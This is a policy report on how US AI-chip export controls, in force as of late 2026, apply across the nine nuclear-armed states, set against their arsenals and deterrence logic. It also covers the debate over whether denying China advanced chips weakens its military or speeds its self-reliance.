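# Export controls, technology transfer and the military AI gap among nuclear-armed states

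## Nuclear deterrence, military AI and export controls in outline

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They have very unequal access to the chips, data, software and engineers behind military artificial intelligence (AI). Some of that inequality reflects wealth and industrial history, and some is deliberate. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The policy affects nuclear strategy as well as trade, because it raises the question of whether a nuclear-armed state becomes more vulnerable to attack, or comes to believe that it has, when another denies it the inputs to AI. A government may misjudge how vulnerable it is, but it will still act on that judgement.

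### The nine arsenals

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and could be used by armed forces, though many would need some preparation first. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian.

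| State | Military stockpile | Deployed on missiles or at bases | Main means of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Land-based missiles, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Land-based missiles, submarines, bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | Missiles in silos and on mobile launchers, six submarines, some bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines, Rafale aircraft with cruise missiles |
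| Britain | 225 | 120 | Four submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | Aircraft, land-based missiles, three submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Aircraft, land-based missiles |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Jericho ballistic missiles, aircraft |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles, short-range to intercontinental |

Some of these numbers are much firmer than others. The American one is based on an official count of 3,748 warheads in September 2023, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally since updated to 2026. Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but the estimate of 90 is based on its delivery systems and American intelligence assessments. North Korea has material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled fewer. Britain stopped publishing its figures in 2021, and France stopped in early 2026.

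China's arsenal is growing fastest. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, but El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reports that China added only about 20 in 2025 by SIPRI's count. China would have to build four or five times as fast to meet the Pentagon's forecast. Even then it would have about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). No treaty now limits the Chinese, American or Russian arsenals. New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. The three countries' leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen that November, as the Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’* reported, but set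 no limits.

### Why a small arsenal has less margin

Deterrence means dissuading an attack by the prospect of retaliation. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with devastating force. Counterforce attacks threaten that ability because they target an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. They do not require nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons, and Kristensen and Korda judge that some of those bases have nuclear missions.

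A larger arsenal gives more protection because more warheads survive an attack that destroys a given share of them. If an attack destroys a share *f* of an arsenal of *N* warheads, (1 − *f*) × *N* survive. At 95 per cent destruction, Russia would have 220 warheads left, China 31 and North Korea 3. At 99 per cent, Russia would have 44, China 6 and North Korea probably none, and missile defences might stop some of the surviving warheads. An improvement in an attacker's aim or intelligence that would still leave Russia able to retaliate might therefore leave North Korea unable to.

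In practice, an attacker targets submarines, silos, launchers, storage sites and command posts rather than individual warheads, so an arsenal's survival depends on how many of these the attacker must find and how well they are hidden. Britain keeps at least one submarine on patrol at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. An attacker would face all 40 unless it could find that submarine, and finding it would remove most of Britain's ability to retaliate. Pakistan has no nuclear-armed submarine in service and keeps its warheads in central storage, apart from its missiles. It has more warheads than North Korea, but its safety depends on getting them out of storage in time.

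Strategic stability is a condition in which no side sees an advantage in striking first or feels pressure to do so. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, says that war remains possible in a stable relationship, but only as a deliberate choice. Stability weakens when a government doubts that its weapons would survive an attack, because it then has a reason to use them early.

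One answer to that doubt is launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any of them land. Missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads make this more tempting, since one such missile can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades with this danger in mind. China appears to be moving towards the same posture. The Pentagon assesses that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. China still declares that it would never use nuclear weapons first.

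Launch on warning makes a state vulnerable to false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the reading and reported a malfunction to his superiors.

### What AI needs, and what armed forces use it for

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses "AI" as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve problems that once required human thought, such as interpreting images, handling language or guiding a machine through a multi-step task. Older systems followed rules that programmers wrote. Most current ones use machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in data.

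Machine learning has four main inputs. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, supplied by large numbers of specialised chips working together. Data are the examples from which a model learns, such as text, photographs, radar returns and recordings of submarines. Algorithms are the methods that turn data and compute into a working model. Skilled people choose the methods, clean the data and maintain the systems. The inputs can partly substitute for one another, so a team with better algorithms can reach the same result with fewer chips. In some military fields data are the scarcest input. For instance, there is no large set of recordings of real nuclear attacks, so a missile-warning algorithm would have to learn from simulations.

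The difference between training a model and running it matters throughout the argument over chips. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the examples. Running the model, also called inference, applies the finished parameters to a new case. By a common rule of thumb for language models, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word-fragment of training text, and running takes about two per parameter for each word-fragment read or written. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a single chip performing a quadrillion operations a second about 190 years. The same chip would take a fifth of a second to write an answer 1,000 fragments long. Running can still use a lot of compute in total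 if millions of people use the model or if it works through long chains of reasoning before it answers.

A trained model is also a file that can be copied, so a state may be able to run a model it could not have trained. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Others keep their parameters private, including most developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

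The military uses fall into five broad groups, with very different appetites for compute:

- **Sensing and target recognition.** Algorithms sort images, radar signals and sonar recordings, and combine them into a picture of where an enemy's forces are.
- **Decision support.** Software summarises intelligence, forecasts an opponent's moves or proposes courses of action to a commander.
- **Autonomous vehicles and weapons.** Bruun and colleagues give the usual description of an autonomous weapon: once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.
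- **Cyber operations.** Models find flaws in software, which their users can then exploit or repair.
- **Weapons design.** Engineers use AI to speed up simulations and to search through possible shapes and materials.

Nuclear command is a smaller and more secretive field. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI is used there mostly for support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and monitoring forces, and that it has no role in launch authority or targeting. If so, AI affects deterrence today mainly through intelligence, surveillance and conventional strike, which might threaten another state's nuclear forces.

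### How an export control works

Technology transfer is the movement of goods, designs, data or expertise from one state to another, by sale, aid, study, copying or theft. An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending specified goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), including AI chips.

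An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a number and a technical description. If a product matches an entry, the destination determines whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security consider the country, the buyer and the intended use before granting or refusing one. Sellers can design products to fall just outside the technical descriptions. After the first chip rules of October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that the bureau found to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and the bureau widened the rules a year later.

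*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes three further controls that apply even when a product is not on the list. The Entity List names foreign organisations, such as the Chinese technology company Huawei, that may receive specified goods only under licence. End-use controls apply to otherwise unrestricted goods when the buyer intends to use them for a listed purpose, such as building weapons of mass destruction or, since 2022, making advanced chips in China. Controls on services restrict what American citizens and companies may do to help such projects, even when no American product is supplied.

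Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls can also cover goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. A chip from a factory in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence before it goes to a Chinese customer. By December 2024 the Commerce Department had extended the rule to some foreign chip-making machines that contain any American chip, and it counted any chip made with American machines as American. CSIS reads this definition as covering practically every chip in the world.

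Washington still depends on other governments to make its export controls work. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The main international forum for dual-use controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, requires unanimity and does not allow measures aimed at a particular state. The Netherlands and Japan have used their own laws to restrict exports of chip-making equipment, but neither has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Since 2020, China has copied much of the American system, including the entity list.

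Chips are the easiest of the four inputs to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Customs officers can inspect a shipment and a regulator can ask a manufacturer for its sales records. An algorithm may appear in a public paper, a data set can cross a border in seconds, and an engineer can change employers. Control over chips is still far from complete. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model that sent American technology shares down in early 2025, on chips that it could lawfully buy until October 2023. Smugglers can move chips in small packages, and a customer can rent computing power in another country without importing anything.

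### From a licence refusal to a nuclear decision

Export controls can affect the risk of nuclear war only if they lead to a capability gap, the gap makes a state see itself as vulnerable, and that state responds. Any of these steps may not happen.

An export control creates a military gap only if the restricted goods matter for the military task and the target state cannot get them, or something nearly as good, elsewhere. A shortage of the chips used to train frontier models may do little harm to a navy whose sonar software runs on ordinary processors. It would do more harm if decision support or cyber operations came to depend on the best general-purpose models.

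A gap produces vulnerability only if it affects the survival of nuclear forces. Falling behind in air force logistics software, for example, does not make a country's submarines easier to find. Planners may overestimate their vulnerability because they tend to assume the worst about a rival's secret programmes. A government may also underestimate it by overrating its own defences. Korda warns in SIPRI's announcement that leaders in authoritarian systems may not receive accurate data during a nuclear crisis.

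A government that feels exposed can build more warheads, hide them better, move to launch on warning, give commanders advance authority to fire, make or smuggle the missing chips, or negotiate. It might also use force or sabotage now because it expects the balance to worsen later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds automation to these options. It mainly argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces, which would make North Korea and perhaps Pakistan the most likely to be tempted. The article also gives reasons for doubt, since armed forces want reliable weapons and leaders dislike handing over control of nuclear use, and it acknowledges that the evidence is too thin to settle the point. Russia does not fit the claim well, because it has the largest stockpile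 but has still pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. The article attributes this to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are inferior.

It is even harder to link any actual response to export controls. By the Pentagon's count, China's stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, and the chip controls began during that rise. But outside analysts found China's new silo fields in satellite images in 2021, before the controls, so the build-up cannot have started as a response to them. Kristensen and Korda give most weight to a motive that all nine nuclear-armed states share, which is to keep a secure second-strike capability as their adversaries' offensive and defensive forces improve. Chip controls could strengthen that motive if Beijing expects AI to improve its adversaries' forces.

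## What each nuclear-armed state may buy under the rules of December 2026

American export rules vary widely across the other eight nuclear-armed states. Companies in Britain, France and India can import the most advanced AI chips without a licence. So can companies in Israel, although Israeli firms that design such chips face a new obstacle. Pakistani buyers need a licence, which officials presume they will grant. Chinese buyers may apply for chips that are some way behind the best, while Russian and North Korean buyers can expect a refusal.

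The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten its chip export rules so often since 2022 that a chip's legal status can change twice within a year.

### How the rules spread, 2022 to 2025

The rules of October 2022 covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. BIS said the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". A chip needed a licence if it exceeded two limits, one on its arithmetic speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China slightly slower chips that stayed below the second limit.

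In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and introduced a limit on performance density, a chip's arithmetic power relative to its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explained. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through another country. From November 2023 the requirement depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located. A Chinese company's subsidiary in London therefore needs the same licence as its parent in Shanghai. BIS repeated this point in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

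The December 2024 rules addressed China's efforts to make its own chips. They added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from idling. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering memory, chip-making equipment and related software.

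Until then the rules had mainly targeted China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for advanced chips everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared it to the Allied powers' rationing in the First World War. Eighteen favoured countries, including Britain and France, would have had almost unrestricted access. China, Russia, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes would have had none. India, Israel and Pakistan fell into the large middle tier, where most companies would have competed for a national quota of computing power. The rule also covered the parameters of some advanced models.

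None of this applied in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days before that date the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress (Holland & Knight, 2026). The November 2026 rule repealed the tiers, the quotas and the control on model parameters.

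### What China may buy

American rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Chips can usually do twice as many operations a second if the numbers are half as long, so a chip's TPP is similar whichever format the manufacturer advertises.

Nvidia designed its H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay within the October 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government halted sales of the chip to China by requiring a licence. It agreed to let sales resume in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from Chinese H20 sales. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

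President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times as high. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the resulting January 2026 rule, under which officials consider applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so officials still presume that they will refuse applications for it.

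The written conditions are strict. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that its maker sells for use in the United States, and a laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. The seller must list any remote users from China, Russia, North Korea and five other places. Sales to military buyers or for military uses remain banned, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA) cannot lawfully obtain an H200 this way. But BIS depends heavily on the Chinese purchaser to enforce this ban, because the purchaser screens the people who log in to its machines.

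The United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imported semiconductors on 14 January 2026, with exemptions for uses such as American data centres, according to Shibolet's *Q1 2026 International Trade Regulation Update* (2026). A chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it goes to China, so the tariff is in effect a charge on sales to China.

China can refuse chips that the United States has licensed for export. Chinese customs officers can stop a shipment, and the government can tell companies not to order, as it did with the H20. The January rule sets out what Nvidia may apply to sell, but is not evidence of how many H200s Chinese companies have received.

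### Renting what one may not buy

For three years, Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as operators there built data centres that served Chinese customers. As early as October 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned about such rentals and was still considering how to respond, as Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) notes.

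BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule now in force, restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and North Korea. BIS justifies the restriction partly on the grounds that such companies' models could help to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons".

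The threshold is easier to picture in chips. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

- TPP of one H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H100s needed to pass the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is 760 chips, in 95 servers of eight. For newer hardware, the number of chips falls to 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

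A cluster just below the threshold is useful but far from the frontier. The 100-billion-parameter model that would take a single chip about 190 years to train would take 757 H100s three months, if each sustained the same quadrillion operations a second. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of that speed, so training would take seven or eight months. At that speed, a run a hundred times larger would take more than 60 years. The threshold would hardly limit a company that only wanted to run an open-weight model for a modest number of users.

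Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid:

- BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot split one large cluster between two buildings.
- The rule applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains or supplies a model for a Chinese company.
- It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers years after it bought the chips.
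- If a data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS considers applications case by case. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it.

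A second test can apply to much smaller clusters. BIS now interprets a 2023 control as requiring a supplier to get a licence if a company from an embargoed country uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese company that rented all of a 100-chip facility would trigger this requirement, even though the facility would be far below 12 million TPP.

The new threshold leaves a large gap. It does not cover chips in US data centres, because an export licence applies to goods that leave the country, as National Law Review notes. A Chinese company could therefore rent those chips without triggering the new control. The American operator would still have to consider older restrictions on helping foreign weapons or military-intelligence programmes, and BIS warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies can be a sign of such work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds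 Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

To make the chips themselves harder to divert, the rule also requires a licence to ship them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips there without a licence if their suppliers file monthly reports, but they are not exempt from the rental control.

The legal basis for controlling rentals is doubtful. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data-centre company that challenged the rule in court could quote that advice. BIS also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote use. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access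 Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* records that the House of Representatives passed the bill, but WilmerHale found that it had not become law by 18 November 2026. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before the present Congress ends in January.

### India, Israel and Pakistan

The regulations sort countries into overlapping groups, some for partners and some for countries that raise a particular concern, but have no category for nuclear-armed states. A country's groups, listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, largely determine whether exports to it need a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any country in group D:1 (national-security concern), D:4 (missile-proliferation concern) or D:5 (arms embargo), unless that country is also in partner group A:5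 or A:6.

India is in A:5, alongside Britain and France, and in none of the groups of concern. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States put organisations in both countries on the Entity List. It later eased its controls on India in stages, while India's nuclear arsenal kept growing. In 2011 BIS took nine Indian organisations off the list and removed India from the nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile groups. In 2018 it moved India to A:5, citing the country's status as a major defence partner.

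Israel is still in the missile group, but it is exempt from the licence requirement because it is also in A:6, a partner group with fewer privileges than A:5. Israeli companies can therefore import Nvidia's best chips freely, which they could not have done under the Diffusion Rule.

Israeli companies have more trouble with chips of their own design. BIS worries that Chinese companies will have AI processors made at foreign factories, so a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres and need a licence. Designers can avoid this presumption mainly by having "approved" status, which BIS grants to individual companies on application, or "authorized" status, which depends on where a company has its headquarters and is not open to those based in Israel. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers of advanced chips will face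 immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. An Israeli start-up may be able to buy a rack of Nvidia processors but be unable to collect its own from a factory in Taiwan until somebody obtains a licence. A BIS rule of April 2026 set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for approved status applications.

Pakistan is in the missile group and in neither partner group. An ordinary Pakistani company needs a licence to import an advanced chip, but the stated policy is a presumption of approval. Some Pakistani organisations connected with the country's nuclear and missile programmes are on the Entity List, and for them the usual presumption is denial.

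For India and Israel also, an exporter needs a licence to sell a chip that it knows will go into the country's nuclear-weapon programme, but not to sell the same chip to a commercial data centre. These controls depend on what the exporter knows, and an exporter selling general-purpose chips to a university or cloud company has little indication of who will eventually use them.

### The nine states compared

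The rules for chip-making tools are simpler. In October 2023 BIS extended its special controls on them to Macau and all arms-embargoed countries, as JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* (2023) reported. Older national-security controls apply more widely, but India has been free of many of them since 2018, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *India Is Movin' on Up…From A6 to A1*. Dutch and Japanese machines may also need a licence from the Dutch or Japanese government.

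| State | Advanced AI chips | Computing power rented abroad | Chip-making tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No export licence for domestic use | No restriction | No export licence for domestic use |
| Britain | No licence | No restriction | Outside the special controls |
| France | No licence | No restriction | Outside the special controls |
| India | No licence | No restriction | Outside the special controls; many older licence requirements lifted |
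| Israel | No licence for imports; local designers of AI chips need approved status or a licence for their manufacturer | No restriction | Outside the special controls; some tools need a licence |
| Pakistan | Licence, approval presumed; denial usual for listed organisations | No restriction on ordinary companies | Outside the special controls; some tools need a licence |
| China | Licence; H200-class chips case by case for civilian buyers, denial presumed for better ones | Supplier needs a licence above 12 million TPP or half a data centre's capacity | Licence under the special controls |
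| Russia | Licence, denial presumed | As for China, with wider sanctions in addition | Licence under the special controls |
| North Korea | Licence, denial presumed | As for China, with a near-total embargo in addition | Licence under the special controls |

Foreign companies with chip factories in China could once import most American chipmaking tools without individual licences. BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end this privilege. It said it would license what those factories need to keep operating, but nothing that would expand them or upgrade their technology. Enforcement can be slow. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, sent machines worth about $126 million through South Korea to a Chinese company on the US Entity List in 2021 and 2022, but did not agree to pay a penalty, set at twice that amount, until February 2026.

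A state's position in the table can change even if its nuclear policy does not. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates out of the missile group and into A:5, citing its military partnership with the United States and its promises to prevent diversion. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five that now need licences because of diversion risk, after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

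## The arguments for and against denying rivals advanced chips

American governments have rewritten the chip rules so often partly because they disagree about what the rules can achieve. Supporters of denial think withholding advanced chips keeps rivals' armed forces weaker. Critics think it does little to weaken those forces and speeds up rivals' efforts to do without American technology. The dispute is almost entirely about China, the only restricted state with an AI industry large enough to be a major customer or competitor. Most people on both sides want the United States to stay ahead, and few raise the separate objection that a wide lead over a nuclear-armed rival is itself dangerous.

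### The case for denial

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the policy's aims in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), three weeks before the first chip rules. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips, on which many other technologies depend. He also said sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, which showed that controls could raise an adversary's costs and eventually "degrade their battlefield capabilities".

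Denying a whole country advanced chips goes well beyond keeping a particular component out of a particular weapon, so it needs a longer justification. The supporters' argument has four steps, and it fails if any of them is wrong.

The case for denying rivals advanced chips begins with the claim that computing power limits what an AI developer can do. David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes this argument in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He accepts that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government that can mobilise resources, but argues that it lacks computing power and that this is likely to decide the contest. A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. A shortage therefore slows research as well as the finished product, and Chinese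 companies complain of one.

Supporters also claim that AI will decide military advantage. Feith gives two examples from 2025. Israel struck dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of a war, and Ukraine launched autonomous drones from inside Russia at strategic aircraft on the ground. The Ukrainian attack bears directly on deterrence because strategic bombers are part of Russia's nuclear forces. But neither attack shows that such operations require the most advanced chips. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), House testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, lists ten military fields in which Nvidia's H200 would help China, including nuclear weapons and precision strike. The list does not show how much any of these fields depends on the chip.

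Chinese officers' expectations support the claim better. In testimony published by CSIS, its AI specialist Gregory Allen said that China's military leaders expect AI to transform war as much as mechanisation did. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that the PLA wants AI to combine sensor data, choose targets faster and advise commanders. He suggests that the PLA may want such advice more than other armed forces do because its officers lack combat experience. The PLA's interest in underwater sensor networks may reflect a wish to track American submarines.

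The third step is that civilian advances reach the PLA, which is why the 2022 rules covered China as a whole and not just its armed forces. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Allen's CSIS analysis of those rules, describes China's policy of "military-civil fusion" as a way to make the best commercial AI always available to the military. Sullivan later wrote in Foreign Affairs that China has no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms.

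Bresnick identifies two ways American chips can help the PLA. Middlemen can buy the chips for it, although Bresnick sees no sign that American companies supply it directly. A Chinese company can also train a language model on American chips, and the PLA can adopt the model. Screening buyers does not prevent the second, because an approved civilian company could use H200s to train an open-weight model that the PLA then downloads.

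Finally, supporters argue that controls delay rivals even when some chips get through. According to FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), smugglers deliver chips in small, irregular batches, often at a large markup and without warranties or updates. Training a large model requires many matching chips that work together for weeks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that chips fail or become obsolete within a few years, so smugglers have to keep replacing them. CNAS therefore wants stricter controls on chip-making machines, which determine what China can produce itself.

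This last step is more convincing for training models than for running them, because an army might need only a few hundred chips to run a finished model at a few headquarters, and smugglers could deliver that many.

### A delay or a permanent lead

Supporters of denial disagree about how long it must work. Bresnick calls controls "a delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time, because Chinese organisations will keep designing chips and adapting to shortages. In this view, American forces should use that time to adopt AI themselves, protect their units from AI-enabled surveillance and prepare for enemies who feed false data to decision-support software, since the delay will achieve little otherwise.

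Two analysts interviewed by The Cipher Brief, a security news site, take a similar view. James Sanders of CNAS expects China to eventually build a fully domestic AI chip industry. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants the strategic balance to favour the United States when that happens. Allen likewise told The Wire China that the 2022 rules concerned China's future capacity and were not an attempt at "crushing China immediately in AI".

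Sanders also explains why a shortage of chips should produce a delay. Developers need ever more computing power to push the frontier forward, but the amount needed to reach any given level of capability falls over time. Suppose that this amount falls by a factor of *g* each year, and that a rival has 1/*k* of the computing power with which the leader reached a certain level. The rival will reach the same level after log *k* ÷ log *g* years:

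- With a tenth of the computing power and a threefold fall each year: log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years
- With a hundredth of the computing power: log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Making the shortage ten times worse only doubles the delay. The threefold fall is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the rival has a fixed stock of chips and learns better methods as soon as the leader does. The rival would catch up sooner if it acquired more chips, and later if the leader kept its methods secret.

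In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, proposed keeping China's total computing power below a tenth of America's. The United States would sell China chips only slightly better than the best China could make itself. But a country's total matters less than what its best-equipped laboratory can use. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, argues that China could concentrate its chips so that at least one laboratory kept up with its American competitors. Harithas compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which a state can deter a rival without having as many weapons.

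Other supporters want to keep China behind indefinitely. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, said in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up" (quoted in Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). Sullivan's phrase fits either aim, since a country can seek the largest possible lead without expecting it to last.

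Harithas gives the main reason for wanting a permanent lead. Strategic planners believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will found a "hundred-year dynasty". AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If the planners are right, delaying rivals by two years might be enough, provided the United States reached AGI in that time. If AGI arrives gradually and followers reach each stage a little later, the United States would have to keep renewing its lead.

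Even Harithas does not expect a perfect embargo. Harithas thinks China could match the largest American training runs for a while by combining smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips. Controls would work later, if a single frontier model came to require millions of chips and China could not get enough from these sources. Harithas also warns that China might get around the shortage with algorithms that need less computing power or with new kinds of chip.

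The two aims imply different tests of success. If a Chinese laboratory matched an American model after 18 months, Raimondo's policy would have failed. Bresnick's might still have succeeded, provided American forces had used those months well.

### The case that denial misfires

Critics doubt that denying China advanced chips hinders the PLA much. Many military systems run on modest hardware, as Bresnick acknowledges for computer vision, the software that identifies objects in images. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, wrote in early 2026 in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that there was no evidence of any armed force using an advanced generative model (one that produces text, images or code) that would be decisive in a future war. He treats the race to superintelligence as a separate argument about a theoretical advantage five to ten years away. Jensen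 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Fox Business that China's chip supply was "more than ample" for national security (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*).

Controls may also come too late to affect the forces that China would use in a war this decade. American intelligence agencies believe that President Xi has told the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by 2027. Jennifer Kavanagh, a military analyst quoted in Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024), said that the December 2024 rules would not stop technologies due by 2027 and were probably aimed at capabilities for 2035. Allen might agree, since he has said that the 2022 rules were about the future. But the delay counts against denial if its harms come before its benefits.

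Most critics' main objection is that denial helps China become self-reliant. In *‘I take full responsibility’*, a statement to Congress in December 2026, Huang said that restrictions give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market". A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its chips and later sell them abroad. Huang thinks the United States let China take the lead in 5G mobile networks in a similar way. If Chinese developers also write software for Huawei's chips, they have less reason to return to Nvidia. Washington then has less leverage, since it can only threaten to withhold what China still buys.

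Triolo makes the same argument about chip-making machines. When Chinese factories cannot buy American tools, Chinese toolmakers can use those factories to test and improve their own, while American toolmakers lose revenue that would have paid for research. The controls also forced American companies to withdraw staff from Chinese factories, so the United States knows less about what those factories can do. Rasser accepts that a technologically independent China would be more likely to spring a strategic surprise, but thinks it unrealistic to expect China to stay dependent.

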